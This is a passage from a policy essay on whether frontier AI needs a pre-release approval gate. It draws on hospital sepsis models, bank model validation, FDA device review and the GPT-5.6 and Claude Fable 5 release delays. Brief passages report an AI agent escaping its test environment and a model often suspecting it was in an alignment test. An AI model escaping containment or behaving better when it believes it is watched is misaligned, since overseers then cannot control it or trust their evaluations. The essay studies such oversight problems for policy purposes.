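FDA review might not have stopped the model. Epic could have submitted its own favourable figures, and the FDA has cleared many AI devices with no reported clinical study. An independent test on patients from hospitals that had not supplied the original data exposed the weakness.

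### Hospitals as their own reviewers

Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. That September, the FDA issued final guidance under which software that warns of emergencies such as sepsis counts as a medical device. In April 2024, the FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis.

The FDA loosened parts of its guidance in January 2026. Previously, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent alerts such as sepsis warnings still fall outside the exemption because doctors have too little time to check the reasoning behind them.

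Only the hospital reviews exempt tools. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias.

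The figures from a 2024 survey are higher. According to the federal health technology office's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), 71% of hospitals used such models. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated the models for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% checked them after launch. Some of the increase may reflect differences in how the two reports counted answers. Both reports rely on hospitals' own answers, and neither shows how thorough the tests were or how often a hospital dropped a tool that failed.

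Small hospitals may lack the staff to test a model but still have enough data to do so. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would see 140 sepsis cases if 7% of admissions involved sepsis, as at Michigan. If the model caught a third of them, its true detection rate would probably be between 25% and 41%, which is precise enough to reject a claim of 60%. A vendor or a group of hospitals could do the analysis for many sites at once.

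### Tools that stop being models

Activity can also escape review without leaving the firm. A bank's validators check models, so a team in a hurry has a reason to call its product something else. Suppose a team builds a statistical score that decides which customers get a higher credit limit, then turns the score into a table of fixed cut-offs and registers the table as a "business rule". The customers get the same decisions, but validation may no longer apply. The 2011 guidance defined models broadly to prevent this, while SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The table in this example arguably still counts as a model because it came from a statistical score, but someone has to notice that origin for the table to be treated as one.

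The Bank of England anticipated this problem in its 2023 principles on model risk, where it asks banks to consider applying the controls they use for models to important rule-based calculations that do not meet the definition of a model.

There is little evidence on how often relabelling happens. The closest measure for banks comes from ProSight, which found that most kept AI in a separate inventory in 2026 and that many never validated what was in it. This does not show evasion, because many of those systems were never models, and ProSight's figures do not show whether any had been moved from the model inventory. But a bank with two inventories can move a tool between them without changing any code, and the boundary is easy to dispute. GAO notes that some regression techniques in use for decades could arguably count as AI.

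Some evidence suggests that activity moved into review instead. Banks' model inventories grew before 2026 partly because banks were counting more tools as models. One would expect this while examiners could object to a model missing from the inventory.

The clearest warning comes from New York City, which since July 2023 has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether each of the others used no such tool, broke the law, or decided that its tool was not covered.

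Bank examiners could do better because they can see each bank's model inventory. They could list the tools removed from it after April 2026 and check which ones still run the same code for the same purpose. At banks that validate tools with risk scores above a cut-off, they could also look for an unusual number of tools scored just below it. Neither count appears to have been published.

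## Which findings carry over to frontier AI deployment gates

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers face checks that resemble parts of the rules for banks, medical devices and encryption, but no American or European law requires approval before release. Even so, the US government held up one release and interrupted another in June 2026.

### The gates in December 2026

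Developers wrote the first gates themselves, in safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they add when a model has them. Before launching GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested whether its strongest version, Sol, could break into the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so it stayed below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI set that threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results. Bank validators also work for the firm whose models they check, but examiners review their work.

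Governments have since added their own rules. The table draws on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

| Rule | In force from | What developers must do | Power over a release |
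|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14409 | June 2026 | Nothing; they may give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners | None under the order |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | Fines afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines afterwards |
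| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No approval step |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 for enforcement | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | The Commission can restrict sales and fine up to 3% of turnover |

The state laws mostly require disclosure. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. The Illinois audits will resemble a bank's periodic revalidation more than a pre-deployment review. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, so these laws may not last in their present form.

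The European Commission has stronger powers, including fines that can rise with the developer's size, but it can use them without having approved the model first. China comes closest to requiring approval. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), companies offering the public AI services that could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, regulators also test these models before launch, but mainly for political content, so the tests offer little evidence about gates for dangerous capabilities.

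### Two delays under a voluntary system

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. The department's order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Most users lost access to it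 for 19 days. Because the model was already on sale, the episode was closer to a recall than to a delayed approval.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) gave 9 July as the public launch date.

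The public waited 13 days longer than the approved companies, but the adoption delay may have been shorter or longer than that. Fortune reports that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch, which would have filled almost the whole wait even without the government's request. But OpenAI had also been showing the model to officials for a month before the preview, and might otherwise have launched earlier.

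It is disputed whether the government was exercising a power of approval. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that no permission "is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. Under the executive order, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. That clause does not ban licensing outright, because it leaves other powers in place, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. OpenAI had just seen those controls used when officials approached it two weeks later. Anthropic has since promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

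SR 11-7 became binding in a similar way, through pressure from examiners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the federal system as de facto licensing. That seems a fair description of the incentive, but it overstates the record a little, since the government has openly restricted two model families and both were on general sale within three weeks.

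### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of gate, with limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, average the logarithms of those probabilities and reverse the sign. The result is called the loss:

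loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of 8, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a level that developers agree not to go below until they can monitor what a model below it does.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. It also said it had borne "a real competitive cost" in September, when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. That cost is plausible, but OpenAI's description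 is not a measurement of it.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. German banks behaved in a comparable way, and their risk estimates fell below the true default rates once lower estimates began to save them capital.

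In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap on perplexity would miss by comparing the scores of models that anyone can download on an index of many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more money into whatever the cap did not cover.

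Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track key measures. None of those tasks would let them stop a release, and JPMorgan's reviewers in 2012 approved the model despite their objections.

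### The case for approval before release

The best argument for mandatory approval is that a developer would bear only a small part of the harm a dangerous model could do, so it would test too little. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes this argument and adds that competition rewards companies for cutting safety work. Developers also know much more about their models than the public does and have little reason to publish bad news.

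Requiring approval gives companies a reason to produce evidence. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak argue that drug companies obey the rules because they cannot sell without approval, while rich technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. The stent research supports part of this, since companies ran trials to satisfy the FDA and European doctors learned from the results.

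*Certified Safe* adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The application would cover the schedule, the model's expected abilities and the security measures. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would design an experiment for each. The developer would then run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would get a document stating how the developer could deploy it. One reason to start before training is that a foreign government could steal a finished model before its release.

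According to *Certified Safe*, American commercial flights have had two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the FAA had certified that aircraft as a modification of a much older one. Aircraft reviewers can draw on decades of accident investigations, but a regulator of frontier AI would have to write its first requirements without them, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main obstacles.

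### The case against

Daniel Carpenter, whose studies of drug deadlines and buyer confidence were discussed earlier, doubts that the FDA's method suits frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments plus a government licence that depends on the results. They identify four ways in which it fits frontier AI badly.

The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule at a stated dose, while a company can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or build it into other software. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the harms, whereas a drug trial can be designed around a known disease and a chosen error rate. The risks can also spread to people who never used the model, and responsibility is divided among the companies that train models, adapt them and sell services based on them. Carpenter and Ezell leave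 open the possibility of approval later, but suggest that regulators first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. Their doubts are more credible because Carpenter has argued elsewhere that approval can help a market work.

Others object mainly to the delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded to a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, that companies should release advanced models only after proving them safe, as with drugs. The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically lasts. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those years are spent on discovery and trials, and the FDA aims to review most drugs within ten months. But even a ten-month review would last as long as some models stay in use.

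An equal delay for every model would not shorten that life, because each model's successor would be delayed too, but it would keep the public ten months behind what developers had. The damage would be greater if some developers escaped the review, because customers could move to them, as American borrowers moved to non-bank lenders.

The essay also argues that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand long waits, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot. Some evidence from medical devices supports this. Small firms were less likely to pioneer new devices, and inexperienced firms entered in large numbers after the FDA relaxed review. The essay's last objection is that a court might treat a licence requirement for releasing AI models as unconstitutional prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it happens), because the models produce text and images.

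The Cato Institute also opposes licensing, but considers the present arrangement worse in some respects. The FDA has to make technical decisions under powers that Congress defined, and companies can challenge those decisions. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back, after it had tested them with officials and, by its own account, been assured that they were safe. This is a good criticism of how the government stopped Fable 5, and it also supports writing the gate into law. Cato therefore asks Congress for a narrow regime that covers only significant risks.

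### Requirements that nobody has published

Stern found that the first device of a new type waits longer for approval than later ones. This probably carries over to frontier AI, at least in direction, because every frontier model is new in some respect and the government has not told the public what it tests for. It finished a testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The benchmarks for cyber ability are classified under the executive order.

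The FDA's guidance on stents described the evidence that makers should supply and how reviewers would judge it, without giving away any answers. The government could do the same for AI and still keep the test questions secret, which matters because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from the questions. According to Bove, Anthropic is already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. That scale could become part of the guidance.

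Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. A start-up that does not know the criteria cannot prepare for them, and may sell its technology to a larger company or avoid building models the rules might cover.

The length of the delay Stern found is much less likely to carry over. The devices in that study were delayed by months, while GPT-5.6 was delayed by about two weeks. But the two-week delay came from a single negotiation between a leading company and an administration eager to avoid looking like a regulator, and a formal process could take longer.

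### Models that keep changing

Developers change AI models after release much more often than device makers change heart valves. They retrain the models, give them new tools and adjust the filters that block dangerous requests. Fable 5 came back after 19 days with the same underlying model but extra guardrails that, according to Cato, sent more requests to weaker models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 5% chance of a serious weakness at launch and that each monthly update has a 1% chance of adding one. Over a year, twelve updates have an 11% chance of adding at least one weakness, more than twice the risk at launch. A gate that checks only the first version would miss most of the risk. Similarly, most of the FDA's medical software recalls in the 1990s came from changes that makers made after the first sale.

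Reviewing every update in full would create risks. When someone discovers a jailbreak, users are safer if the developer fixes it the same day. Encryption customers have had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. The DORA surveys also suggest that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are harder to test.

The FDA's method of approving a change plan in advance fits better. Under such a plan, a developer could tighten a safety filter without further approval, provided the new version still refuses a fixed share of dangerous requests on fresh test questions. Changes that add abilities, such as letting a model run programs on other computers, would need a new review. The boundary would be hard to draw because a model can gain abilities from better instructions or from software that a customer writes around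 it. The executive order does not mention updates to models already on the market.

### Rare harms that liability does not cover

When the FDA stopped reviewing familiar, low-risk devices, injuries did not rise. Rogers attributes this mainly to manufacturers' fear of lawsuits. That explanation works only if injured people can identify who harmed them and the manufacturer can pay.

Developers may be unable to pay for the worst AI harms, and victims may be unable to prove which model caused them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and that its developer has $100 billion in assets. A $200 million safeguard that halved the chance would save society $500 million on average, so society should want it. But the developer, like a small device maker, can lose no more than its assets, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million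 on average, less than it costs. The developer would save even less if attackers used the model and victims could not prove which model the attackers had used. Compulsory insurance, which Rogers suggests for small device makers, would help only up to the amount that insurers could pay.

Rare harms also make it hard to learn from experience. If developers release 50 frontier models and none causes a disaster, the chance of a disaster per release could still be as high as 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator who waits for better data may not get it until a catastrophe happens. The FDA, by contrast, had years of injury reports on hospital beds before it dropped review, and Rogers found that relaxing review was safest for device types that had been in use for decades.

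The evidence for relaxing device review gives little support for leaving frontier AI without a deployment gate, but it does not show that a gate would work either. A gate is worth its delay only if reviewers can find the dangerous models, and nobody has measured what share of defects review catches in frontier AI.

Part of the danger from frontier AI also arises before release, whereas a stent in a warehouse cannot hurt anyone. OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment during training, and developers use their strongest models internally for months before release. A gate at the point of sale would miss those risks, so *Certified Safe* starts its process before training and lists unapproved internal use among the main enforcement problems.

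An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a heart valve in a trial cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

### Too few reviewers

Encryption modules spent most of their time in the American certification system waiting for a reviewer. Approving frontier AI should be easier in one respect, because few companies can afford to train such models. *Certified Safe* lists this among the reasons approval could work. But a small review team can develop a long queue even if it works fast enough on average to keep up with submissions.

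Suppose that one team can review a model in 30 days, or 12 models a year, and that developers submit ten a year at unpredictable times. The team is busy for a share u = 10/12 of the year. The standard formula for such a queue gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = 30 days × u / (2 × (1 − u)) = 75 days

On average, developers would spend two and a half times as long in the queue as in the review. A second team would cut the average wait to less than a week. Developers rush to match each other's launches, so real submissions would probably cluster and make the queues longer. A second team would cost little compared with delaying every model by 75 days.

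Reviewers must also be skilled enough to challenge the developers. According to Axios, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions during the tests of GPT-5.6. That speeds up a review but makes the reviewers depend on the company to understand the product. In the FedRAMP programme, Microsoft got its cloud service approved without fully answering the reviewers' questions.

Developers could pay fees to fund more staff, as drug companies do, but the deadlines that came with those fees may have led the FDA to rush some approvals. The executive order's 30-day limit could create similar pressure if a serious doubt arises on day 28.

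### What seven months means for AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this length, mostly for software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) during a delay of T months.

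| Delay | Length | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 between preview and launch | 13 days | 1.09 times |
| Longest government preview under the executive order | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Stern's extra wait for the first device of a new type | 7.2 months | 4 times |
| Interval between Illinois audits | 12 months | 10 times |

Stern estimates that a seven-month delay cost a device maker about 7% of its investment. Over the same period, the length of the tasks that frontier AI models can handle quadruples. The best public models can now handle tasks of up to about 27 hours. If the public were 7.2 months behind, its best models would manage tasks of just under seven hours.

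The fourfold figure measures task length, and tasks four times as long are not necessarily worth four times as much. The estimate also comes largely from software work, where progress has been especially fast. An equal wait for every developer would delay progress by a constant amount without slowing it, but if only American developers waited, foreign competitors could pull ahead by a factor of four or close a gap of that size.

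Fast progress also makes it more dangerous to approve a model with a bad safeguard, because the model is far more capable than last year's and attackers can use newer models to look for its weaknesses. The same doubling time is therefore a reason to make reviews both shorter and more frequent. An annual audit may examine a model that the developer replaced months ago.

### Staged release

A regulator can also allow a product to be used more widely in stages and keep checking it. Utah began a small test of this on 5 October 2026, when it allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then reviews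 only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

A single gate might have required the company to test the service on 500 patients before selling it to anyone. If 100 patients a month wanted the service, everyone would have waited five months. Under the staged plan, the first patients get treatment at once, and during the first stage a doctor can catch a mistake before it reaches them. The delay T falls almost to zero, while the number of people exposed to an undetected fault grows slowly.

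The stages are more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake in 2% of prescriptions, there is an 87% chance that at least one will appear among the first 100 patients. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing any in the first 500 is only 39%. A run of 500 prescriptions without a serious mistake would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.6%. That rate is tolerable for acne creams, because the remaining mistakes are unlikely to do much harm.

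The preview of GPT-5.6 for 20 companies was also a staged release, and Anthropic offered Mythos to a selected group before releasing the more restricted Fable. Staging has an extra benefit in these cases because a model that is good at finding software weaknesses helps both defenders and attackers. If hospitals, banks and utilities get it first, they can repair their systems before anyone else can use it against them. Some of the delay to the public then improves safety directly, regardless of what the reviewers find. The executive order provides for this by letting the government help choose the early partners.

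Staged release is a weaker test for misuse than for mistakes. The patients in Utah's first stage are probably similar to later patients. But the companies the government approved for GPT-5.6 were chosen because they were trustworthy, so they had little reason to try to jailbreak it. Hired attackers could test for misuse in the early stages. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing time to attack its own model before launch, according to Fortune, but outsiders may try things the developer has not thought of.

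The rules for moving between stages also differ. Nolla Health knows in advance that oversight changes after 100 and 500 patients, whereas OpenAI and the government negotiated the end of the preview. A frontier version of the Utah plan could set a minimum number of weeks, a list of attacks testers must try, and the kinds of incident that would send the model back a stage.

A developer can withdraw a model only while it runs on the developer's own computers. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because customers used it over the internet. If a company publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, other people can copy and run it indefinitely. The argument for a strict gate is strongest for these models, because the check before publication has to catch most of the problems.
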